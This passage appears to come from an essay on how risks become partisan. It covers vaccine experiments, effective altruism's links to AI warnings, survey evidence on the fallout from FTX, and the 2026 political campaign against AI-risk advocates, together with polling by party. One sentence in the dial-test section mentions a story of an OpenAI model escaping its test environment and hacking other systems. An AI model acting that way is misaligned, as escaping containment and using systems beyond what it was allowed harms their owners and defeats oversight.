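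In the control group, an estimated 84% of the first type and 74% of the second agreed that the benefits of childhood vaccines outweighed the risks. Among the second type, 73% of the control group were confident in the American Academy of Pediatrics' judgement that vaccines are safe and effective, compared with 64% of those who had read the article. The gap between the two types grew by 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. The first type became more favourable to vaccines, so the article's effect on the whole sample was negligible.

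Two other texts did not reduce the second type's confidence. One described a supposed crisis of falling vaccination rates, and the other gave the true, high rates. This experiment comes closer than the Zika one to testing the effect of contempt, because the article openly scorned people who doubted climate change or evolution. But the question about the Academy's judgement measured both trust in the messenger and belief in its message, so the lower confidence could reflect either.

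### Signs that an issue is becoming divisive

These cases suggest three signs to watch for, though they are too few to show how reliable the signs are.

- News coverage names rival groups. Reporters and commentators start to describe what sort of person fears a danger or dismisses it, as they did with HPV.
- Political leaders take opposite sides. This gives people a party cue even if they never read about the danger itself.
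- The parties move further apart on a factual question. Pollsters have to ask the same question repeatedly to detect this. For example, CIDRAP's *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides* reports that 92% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans think the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine outweigh its risks. One such result establishes a gap but cannot show whether it is growing.

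People's trust in a messenger is a poor measure of what they believe about the facts. According to KFF, the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC for information about vaccines fell from 88% in September 2023 to 55% in January 2026, after Kennedy took charge of federal health policy. Yet 85% of Democrats were still confident that the hepatitis B vaccine was safe. Similarly, if Democrats and Republicans had different opinions of AI companies or campaigners, that would not show that they disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

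### What the theory does not predict

Kahan's theory does not predict which dangers will attract antagonistic memes or which memes will catch on. Campaigners had linked Zika to immigration and climate change by early 2016, but surveys at the time found no political division over the virus. The theory's prediction about policy support in the Zika experiment was also wrong, and the theory does not explain why the climate story did not worry egalitarian communitarians more than the health story did.

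Contempt may be a result of division as well as a cause. People who already disagree about sex or government are more likely to invent insulting slogans about a vaccine, and researchers may then blame the slogans for a dispute that would have happened anyway. If researchers look for antagonistic memes only after a dispute has begun, they will nearly always find some. A better test would record the slogans in early coverage of many new risks, including obscure ones, and then see which risks later divided the parties.

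## How effective altruism became tied to AI warnings, and what FTX changed

Warnings about AI became associated with effective altruism because the movement's donors funded much of the early work on the subject and its members did a good deal of it. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the movement also became associated with fraud. Both links are real, but few Americans knew about either, so the surveys that followed are better evidence about the movement's own members than about the public.

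### Donors, advisers and directors

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. People who began their careers with this money went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The best-known funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which chose its causes much as effective altruists do. The donors tried to reach experts and officials, and the public heard little of it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, still sees a "massive awareness gap with the public".

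Forlini explains that the effective altruists who took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did so because they believed AI could both greatly benefit humanity and do terrible harm. Some of the people warning about AI were therefore earning their living from it.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in Washington through fellowships that placed people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to remote catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. Funders don't necessarily control the advice of the people they pay for, but a legislator who had taken that advice for months before learning about the funding from a newspaper might well suspect that other information had been kept from her.

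The following month, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it and did not accuse him of developing AI too fast. Many commentators nevertheless described the dispute as an attempt by effective altruists to seize control.

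### FTX's ties to the movement and to Anthropic

Sam Bankman-Fried gave the movement money and publicity while he ran FTX. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune and give it away, a plan effective altruists call "earning to give". In early 2022 FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which made grants to protect humanity's long-term future, including some for work on AI safety. The fund's staff resigned that November as the exchange was failing, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

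FTX had also bought a stake in Anthropic, an AI company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the best-known people to warn about the technology. The managers of the bankrupt exchange sold the stake in 2024 for more than FTX had paid and used the proceeds to help repay its creditors. The investment does not implicate Anthropic in FTX's fraud.

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried in early November 2023, between Politico's report and the dispute at OpenAI. Within about five weeks, a close reader of the news could have learned that the movement's donors were paying for AI advisers in Washington, that its most famous donor was a criminal, and that people close to it had tried to remove the head of the best-known AI company.

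### Lost money

FTX's collapse could weaken AI warnings by reducing funding, so that fewer people can study the risks and tell others about them. A donor's bankruptcy would have this effect even if he had been perfectly honest. The collapse could also make the people giving the warnings less credible, and so less likely to persuade anyone who hears them.

*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, an evidence summary posted on the movement's online forum in June 2023, described the end of the FTX Foundation's donations as by far the biggest effect on funding. Fundraisers said that most other major donors had not changed their giving, although a couple had become more cautious about paying for the movement's own growth and a few were giving more to fill the gap. The summary's best guess was that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. The fundraisers' accounts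 are anecdotal, and they come from people with an interest in reassuring other donors. If these accounts are right, donors who distrusted the movement's organisers still trusted the organisations working on AI or malaria.

### What members thought

The most detailed survey of the damage covers the movement's own members. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, surveyed 1,312 of them with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. Their average satisfaction with the community, rated out of 10, was 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. The June 2023 summary gives the fall as 0.5 to 1 point. The higher figure matches the median's fall from 8 to 7.

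Memory may exaggerate such a change, but Rethink Priorities was already running its annual survey of the movement's members when FTX failed, so its researchers could compare answers given before the news with those given afterwards. Satisfaction fell in this comparison too, among both highly and less engaged members.

Rethink Priorities called the fall in satisfaction significant but small. Some readers disagreed, and one commented on the June 2023 summary that such ratings nearly always average between 7 and 9.5, so half a point is much of the range people use. Other figures posted there support this view. Among 951 people with ratings for both dates, 43% became less satisfied, 53% did not change and only 4% became more satisfied. That is a fall of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, although two-thirds of those whose ratings fell lowered them by only one point.

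Trust in leaders fell more visibly. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 31% of members had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, excluding those who had worked for Bankman-Fried's companies. Because of the crisis, 58% of members had concerns about the movement's central organisations and 48% had concerns about those organisations' leaders, but only 25% had new concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy.

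Members who prioritized AI and other threats to the long-term future were less concerned than those who prioritized global poverty, and more inclined to think that the community had responded well. So the people most likely to warn about AI risk seem to have been less shaken by the crisis than other members were. The survey had no question about whether members had become less worried about AI.

Thirty-eight per cent of members also said the crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly. In a follow-up survey of 398 members a year later, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Their audiences would have received the same message with one fewer clue to its source. This may have protected the message from the movement's reputation, but it could have made the members look evasive if a journalist later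 found the connection.

All these surveys miss people who had already left in disgust, and they attract the most committed members. Satisfaction among those who stayed seems to have largely recovered, averaging 7.11 in the movement's 2024 survey, compared with 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020.

### What members did

The summary of June 2023 concluded that the crash had not, overall, affected feelings about the movement very much. In October a critic replied with figures on what people had done. Beneath the summary, the critic described "a clear and sizable deterioration" across a variety of measures:

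- The movement's newsletter had gained an average of 289 subscribers a month between June 2020 and FTX's collapse. From December 2022 to the following September it lost 153 a month.
- New pledges to give away a tenth of one's income were running about 70% below the previous year's rate.
- The number of people giving each month through EA Funds, which distributes donations to the movement's causes, had grown year on year in every month since 2017. Growth stopped in December 2022, and by September 2023 there were about 20% fewer donors than a year before.

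Figures from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and brings many people into the movement, dipped in early 2023 but showed no large lasting effect.

These numbers are better evidence of harm than the satisfaction ratings, because people who cancel a subscription or stop donating have acted on their opinion. They are weaker evidence of lost credibility specifically, since a newsletter can shrink because disillusioned readers leave or because there is less money for advertising to replace readers, and the critic did not have the data to tell which had happened. The fall in donors is harder to attribute to the loss of FTX's money, since these people were giving their own. But some people may have left because of other scandals that came to light in 2023, including a leading member's sexual misconduct.

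### What the public knew

Almost everyone in these figures was already in the movement or close to joining it. Most Americans had not heard of effective altruism, so they could not have lost trust in it. Polls can easily overestimate how many people have heard of it. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, 22% said they were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, a response from researchers who had been tracking the question, explains why that is very unlikely to be true. In one of their own surveys, more than 12% of respondents claimed to have heard of "Globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

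The researchers therefore check what people claim. As *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes, they first show a list that mixes the term with 19 unrelated ones, so that nobody can guess what the survey is about. They then ask people who select "effective altruism" to explain in their own words what it means, and few can.

| Survey of US adults | People surveyed | Claimed to know of EA | Seemed to know of it after checks |
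|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022, before the collapse | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 1,300 | 16% | 1% to 3% |
| February to April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1% to 2% |

The figures in the last column are lower because they use a stricter standard for the explanations. The surveys are too imprecise to detect small changes at such low levels, but they rule out a large rise. The bankruptcy, the conviction and the dispute at OpenAI did not make effective altruism widely known.

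The people who make effective altruism's arguments were no better known. Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey found that William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, were each about as widely recognised as an invented name. More people recognised FTX (16%) and Bankman-Fried (20%), but both figures had fallen since the previous year. Far more people had heard of FTX than could say what effective altruism was, so most people who had heard of FTX presumably did not connect the two.

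### The "99%" and the very large drop

Two figures in the June 2023 summary circulated widely as evidence about the public. About 99% of people who had heard of effective altruism did not mention FTX. Among people who knew of the movement, those who also knew of FTX rated the movement 1.5 standard deviations lower, "with large uncertainty". If ratings followed a bell curve, the typical person who knew of both would have rated the movement lower than about 93% of those who knew only of the movement.

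The summary gives no sample size for either figure, and Rethink Priorities had not published the underlying surveys when the summary appeared. Late in 2023 a Rethink Priorities staff member said that some of its research on opinion after FTX was still unpublished because the organization lacked capacity. The summary also originally overstated how many university students who knew of the movement had brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried. After a reader questioned the numbers, the author changed the count from 18 to 13 out of 233, or 5.6%, because the other five had not encountered the movement before.

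People who do not mention FTX may still know about it. The researchers asked students what they thought effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. A student who joined a campus group in 2021 and was appalled by the fraud a year later could answer both questions truthfully without mentioning FTX. Another reader pointed out that asking people directly whether they had any concerns about the movement would have revealed more.

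Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey provides a better figure for the gap. Under the strict standard, people who knew of effective altruism but not FTX gave the movement an average rating of 5.6, and people who knew of both gave it 4.4. The looser standard gave similar averages of 5.5 and 4.5. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, but the groups were small, since one per cent of 5,600 is only 56 people.

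The gap also doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion fell. Someone who remembers a cryptocurrency scandal two years later probably reads more critical journalism than someone who doesn't, and might have disliked the movement anyway. Rethink Priorities says only that the association with FTX may explain some of the negative opinion. Overall, between 65% and 70% of people who knew of the movement still viewed it favourably.

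### How a large drop disappears in an average

Suppose that the whole gap of 1.2 points is due to FTX. The effect on a group's average opinion of the movement is then

change in average = share who know of both × drop among those who do

Perhaps 20 of every 1,000 American adults know of effective altruism. If half of those 20 also know about FTX, 10 people have lowered their rating by 1.2 points, and the average for all 1,000 has fallen by 0.012 points. The first two rows below use the survey's upper estimate of awareness, and the other rows describe invented groups.

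| Group | Share who know of both | Fall in the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, if half of those who know of EA also know of FTX | 1% | 0.012 |
| American adults, if all of them do | 2% | 0.024 |
| Officials who take some interest in technology | 20% | 0.24 |
| Journalists and staff who work on AI policy | 60% | 0.72 |

The changes in the first two rows are too small for an ordinary poll to detect. If people's ratings typically differ from the average by about 1.5 points, a survey of 5,600 people has a margin of error of about 0.04 points. Pollsters would therefore have found no change in public opinion even if FTX had damaged the movement's standing with every American who knew about both. From their results we can conclude that the public as a whole did not turn against the movement, but not whether the people who write laws or news stories did.

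The calculation treats people who have never heard of the movement as unaffected, which is right only until they hear of it. Rethink Priorities gave survey respondents a short, favourable description of effective altruism that mentioned AI among its causes but not FTX. Of those who had not heard of the movement before, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. The description appealed to 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans. Approval had fallen most among Republicans since the previous year, though the overall drop was very small. Opinion of effective altruism therefore already differed by party before the Trump administration's attacks in 2026 introduced many people to it.

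### Officials and journalists

Very little published evidence shows what happened among the people in the last two rows of the table. In a comment on its December 2022 survey, Rethink Priorities said it had also polled "more elite populations", partly for private clients. It reported that the vast majority of these people had not heard of the movement either and that there was no sign of a significant backlash, though attitudes seemed worse among those who had heard of FTX. Nobody appears to have published the details. "Elite" here means well-educated and informed people in general, most of whom are not involved in AI policy.

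People in Washington are probably more aware of effective altruism than the general public. In the 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities found that knowledge of the movement rose with education and income, was two to three times as common among men as among women, and was higher among people who had attended certain top universities than among those who had attended others. Congressional staff and national reporters are more likely than most people to fit that description, and some of them had worked beside fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid.

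Insiders' accounts are mixed. The June 2023 summary repeats a secondhand claim that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX, and calls it plausible. But one author suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimated how much their colleagues cared about the movement's troubles. Another member of the movement later reported that friendly organisations had said outright that they did not want to be publicly associated with it. Their reluctance may have had several causes, and an organisation can avoid an awkward association without distrusting the people involved.

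Journalists knew about effective altruism's connection with AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article about a poll that asked AI researchers how likely the technology was to cause human extinction, explains the movement and reports critics' complaint that its preoccupation with speculative futures distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. Readers who had never heard of effective altruism were therefore introduced to it as part of a reason to doubt a survey. Critics could have made this complaint even if FTX had never existed, because it has nothing to do with fraud.

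### The experiment that is missing

Researchers have measured what people think of effective altruism, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether its name makes people believe a warning about AI any less. Such an experiment would give everyone the same warning and tell some of them, chosen at random, that it came from effective altruists or that FTX had funded it.

The closest evidence is a set of three studies by Rethink Priorities on how people respond to the movement's vocabulary. In one, about 2,100 Americans saw the names of several ideas, descriptions of them, or both. One of the ideas was effective altruism, described as a movement that looks for the best ways to help others. People liked most of the ideas much less when they saw only the name than when they saw a description, with or without the name, mainly because more people stayed neutral about names they did not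 understand. "Longtermism" did poorly whether people saw the name, the description or both.

In another of the studies, about 1,200 British adults rated several causes and movements on a seven-point scale. AI safety scored 6.00, effective altruism slightly less, and longtermism 4.75. Users of a prediction market had wrongly bet that effective altruism would be more popular than reducing global catastrophic risks. If anything, participants liked AI safety more than the movement that had promoted it. But they were not told that the two were connected, and people can like the idea of making AI safe without believing that AI threatens them.

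In the third study, about 1,400 Americans said how much they would like a movement that devoted resources to various causes. Democrats liked every cause more than Republicans did. The descriptions did not name effective altruism, so a party difference over AI safety would not be enough to show that its reputation caused the difference.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer to testing messengers. In late July 2026, the research firm played groups of conservatives and liberals a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, and listeners turned a dial to show their reactions. Liberals found the script fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the three men with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and the new script was considerably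 more persuasive. However, Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it also changed other parts of the script. It presented the three men as heads of AI companies, not as effective altruists, so conservatives may have been reacting to their wealth or business interests.

Researchers could test this properly without much difficulty. They could show four groups the same warning, attributed to no one, to an author from a university, to an author from an effective altruist organisation, or to that effective altruist author with a sentence about FTX added. They could then ask separately whether people trusted the author, believed the warning and supported a policy. If the label had as large an effect as the strongest partisan warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot experiment, about 0.22 standard deviations, the researchers would need roughly 330 people in each group for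 an 80% chance of detecting it.

The harder problem is that about 98% of Americans don't know what the label means. Researchers would have to explain who effective altruists are, and the result would depend on whether the explanation mentioned malaria nets or Bankman-Fried. They could use such an experiment to predict what would happen if the public learned about the movement from a particular description. To find out how FTX has already affected the warnings, they would have to run it on congressional staff and reporters, who are few and seldom answer surveys.

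## The 2026 campaign against effective altruism and public opinion on AI risk

Few Americans had heard of effective altruism when members of the Trump administration attacked it in September 2026. The attacks came within a week of a warning about AI that reached more than 100 million people, so polls from later that month reflect reactions to both.

### Sixteen days in September

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his accusation that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon added that some people who work on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

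*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's audience with those of more senior safety researchers who had already said much the same. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. This time, colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, a senator on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

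The heads of the AI companies then called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, made similar appeals.

The reply began on *All-In*, a podcast by four technology investors. One of them, David Sacks, had been Trump's AI adviser and still had direct access to him. Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that the hosts spent much of their next episode portraying the alarm as an orchestrated campaign by "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in disaster. Three days later, on 14 September, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an interview at the podcast's conference and told the cheering audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a hoax.

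Early that week the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. By 16 September Sacks was suggesting that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). The next day *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. On 24 September Axios reported that a memo attacking the movement was circulating in the White House.

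Trump also changed who was in charge of AI policy. He announced a new AI czar position on the weekend of 19 September and, on 4 October, a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the force's members.

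### An older accusation

Sacks had been making similar accusations for almost a year. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit a company, and Sacks was accusing Anthropic of frightening the government into regulations that would burden its smaller rivals. Amodei rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

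The following month Sacks argued that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced much of the money behind hundreds of groups favouring strict regulation to a few donors in the effective altruism movement, including Sam Bankman-Fried. The main elements of the September attack, including the FTX connection, therefore existed ten months before Coxon resigned.

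Trump's own supporters faced the accusation too. In May 2026 more than 60 people loyal to him, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. The group behind the letter, Humans First, originated partly with effective altruists. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, this made some of Trump's allies wonder whether it was an "astroturf" group, one that hides wealthy backers behind an apparently grassroots campaign. A conservative messenger can therefore lose some of the advantage of belonging to the audience's group if opponents find a link to an unpopular one.

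The letter also shows that Republicans were getting conflicting cues from their own side. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had called Republicans "the AI party" the previous December, because Trump's views were in effect the party's. But it noted that Bannon and Republican senator Josh Hawley were warning about AI's dangers to children, jobs and safety.

### The memo as a source cue

*Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump wrote the memo with Trump as its intended reader. The adviser, who does not work for the White House, claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network.

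The passages Axios quoted describe the people who think AI is dangerous, and none addresses whether they are right. According to the adviser, effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living, and possible machine minds over Americans. Each contrast sets an outsider against a group that the reader belongs to or cares about. The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and legal protections for "digital minds", but did not tie these directly to Amodei.

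This makes the memo a source cue and comes close to what Kahan calls an antagonistic meme. A reader who accepts it will associate worrying about AI with people who care more about shrimp than families. On Kahan's scales, the contrasts mostly concern hierarchy, because they are about whose interests should come first. They have little to do with free markets, so they could alienate conservatives whether or not they support regulating technology companies.

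The adviser mentioned Bankman-Fried without linking him to any of the listed causes. Associating effective altruists with a convicted fraudster makes them seem dishonest, rather than eccentric, as concern for shrimp might. Bankman-Fried was also far better known than the movement, so for many readers he would be the only familiar part of the story.

Choosing Amodei as the face of the warnings also made them easier to dismiss. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw him as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. A senior official recalled that months earlier, when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". People who associate AI warnings only with Amodei may not realise that Cruz and Bannon had voiced them too.

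Amodei has said in interviews that he is not a member of the effective altruism movement. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who was one of the company's first employees, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These denials concern how people at Anthropic describe themselves, and they are compatible with *Time* magazine's finding, noted by Scribner, that the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. Whether those ties are a good reason to doubt the company's warnings is a separate question.

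Dislike of the movement extends beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". The reporters considered the attacks worrying for investors because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Who promoted the backlash

Sacks called the alarm about AI orchestrated, and Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, made much the same accusation against critics of that alarm. Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting attacks on AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or connecting AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had circulated for some time but became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

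Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with ties to the White House or the AI industry, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading The Future, a political group the industry supports. But Johnston found that commentators with no known industry ties also posted heavily, as did a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups spread warnings about AI as well.

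His evidence shows that people with a financial or political interest were prominent among the critics, but it is weaker evidence that they coordinated. He looked for accounts pushing these arguments, so he can't say what share of all criticism came from insiders. Thousands of people reacting independently to the same famous resignation could also have produced a sudden rise in posts. The memo cannot have caused the rise, because the memo began circulating about two weeks later.

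The same objection applies to Sacks's accusation. Hubinger and Coxon's other former colleagues may have spoken up at the same time because they had planned to, or because 100 million people were suddenly discussing their employer. Payments, shared drafts or private messages would be better evidence for either accusation. The administration's part is clearer, since its officials attacked the movement openly and within a few days of one another.

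### Disbelief and strategic attack

An official who calls a warning false may be saying what he thinks. If he attacks the people giving it, he may do so because he disbelieves the warning, distrusts them, or wants to win an argument about regulation. In the last case, he might attack them even if he thinks the warning is right.

Trump's statements express disbelief most clearly. He told Huang that "the robots will not be taking over", which is a claim about AI rather than about the people warning of it. He had sounded more cautious before his return to office. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* recalls that he worried about fake videos starting a nuclear war and said, "We have to be very careful with it." This doesn't prove that he was insincere in September, since a person can fear what people will do with AI without expecting it to take over.

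Trump's administration had also taken at least one of AI's dangers seriously. In May 2026, Basu reports, the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered overseeing new models before release. Trump then weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders objected that the reviews would take too long and help China. He could have believed the risk was real and still made that decision, because the objection was to the policy's drawbacks.

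The Department of War's slogan presents effective altruism as the opposite of being American and makes no claim about AI, so that readers can take a side without considering the danger. According to Forlini, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" that served to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Like the slogan, his complaint is about the movement's influence, not its evidence.

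Sacks is harder to classify. He has a professional interest in fast AI development, but he had made the same accusation for almost a year, including when there was much less public alarm to counter, so he may well believe it. If true, his claim would be relevant to how far people should believe the warnings, because several warnings from one coordinated group count for less than several independent ones.

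The memo looks most like strategy, since a political adviser wrote it and Trump's surrogates were looking for a useful opponent. The strategy can work even if the adviser isn't engaged in identity-protective cognition himself, which would involve sincere belief. It only requires readers who are inclined to doubt people they see as members of a rival group.

Officials said their main motive was competition with China, and the White House spokesman Kush Desai said Trump's openness to technology leaders had widened America's lead. Forlini reports a further concern that a slowdown could bring down a stock market lifted by AI shares, and describes the attacks as a way to discredit anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. There was also an election in November, and Basu reports that Sacks had given his blessing to an operation costing more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and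 punish candidates who wanted tougher rules.

### Public opinion before and after

Johnston thinks the campaign is working in many ways, whereas Forlini suggests it may have backfired, because opposition to AI seems to have grown since it began. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that poll on 16 September, two days after Trump's call to Huang. Most of the interviews must have taken place before many people could have heard about the attacks, so the poll is better evidence of the effect of the warnings than of the campaign.

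Questions about extinction are also easy to misread, because small differences in wording change the answers greatly.

- In YouGov (2026), a poll from 29 May to 1 June, 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die.
- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters at about the same time, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
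- In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's survey, published on 30 September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival.

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity could answer no to the first two questions and yes to the last two without changing her mind. So the rise from 27% in June to 63% in September does not show that belief in the danger more than doubled. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also overstates the result in its headline, because seeing a moderate risk is not the same as being terrified.

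Other questions were similar enough to compare, and they show almost no change in the country as a whole.

| Question | Before September | Late September |
|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | 63% (Pew, February) and 65% (YouGov, May to June) | 64% (AP-NORC) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac) |

The February figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the March figure from Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, which ran from 24 to 28 September. By then, both Coxon's warning and the administration's attacks had been widely reported.

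The results for each party matter more than the average, because an unchanged average can hide movement in opposite directions, as it did in Kahan's Zika experiment. Before September, the parties differed little or not at all in their concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found no gap in 2025. Clearer Thinking, using data from October 2025, found that politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Two Fox News polls, however, found Democrats somewhat more worried than Republicans. In the December 2025 poll, about 8 in 10 voters, including majorities of both parties, preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China.

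The differences look larger in September. The table uses two more YouGov polls from that month. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives answers by party, and *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives them by ideology. The March figures come from a YouGov survey about technology in general.

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
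|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | May to June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 24 to 28 September 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | about March 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 18 to 21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| | | **Liberals** | **Conservatives** | |
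| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | September 2026 | 61% | 44% | 17 |

In the first two rows, Republicans appear to have become less worried about the pace of AI and Democrats slightly more worried. The fall of about 16 points among Republicans is probably too large to be chance. The AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points for all adults, or about 5 for a group a third of that size. If YouGov's margin for Republicans was similar, the margin for the difference between the polls would be about 7.

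Two polling organisations can still get different answers from the same public, because they recruit people differently and do not always group those who lean towards a party in the same way. YouGov's three main answers add up to 88%, which leaves room for people who were unsure, whereas AP-NORC's add up to 99%. Pushing unsure people to choose would normally raise the share who say "too fast", so this difference probably didn't cause the fall, but the differences in recruitment and party grouping might have.

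The last two rows are a better comparison because the same organisation asked about the same fear both times. Conservatives were no less concerned about AI ending humanity in September 2026 than they had been in 2023. The gap opened because liberals became much more concerned. The gap could have opened at any time in those three years, and conservatives' concern may have risen and then fallen.

"Too fast" is also partly a judgement about policy. A Republican who thinks AI is dangerous but Chinese AI would be worse might well call the pace about right. Ortutay and Sanders found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition with China as highly important, while most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. One Republican they interviewed, Kelly Opp, worried that AI would make people lazy and weaken their personal connections, but added,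 "So the speed doesn't really bother me." The administration's argument about China could have persuaded people like her without changing their beliefs about the danger.

### Distrust of AI companies

People's opinions of AI companies are a poor predictor of whether they believe warnings about AI. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 47% must therefore have distrusted the leaders while sharing a fear that several of them had voiced.

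Distrust of these leaders can even support a warning about AI. One person may distrust Amodei because she thinks he exaggerates the danger to sell his product, while another may distrust him because she thinks he is building something that could kill her. Both would count as distrustful in a poll.

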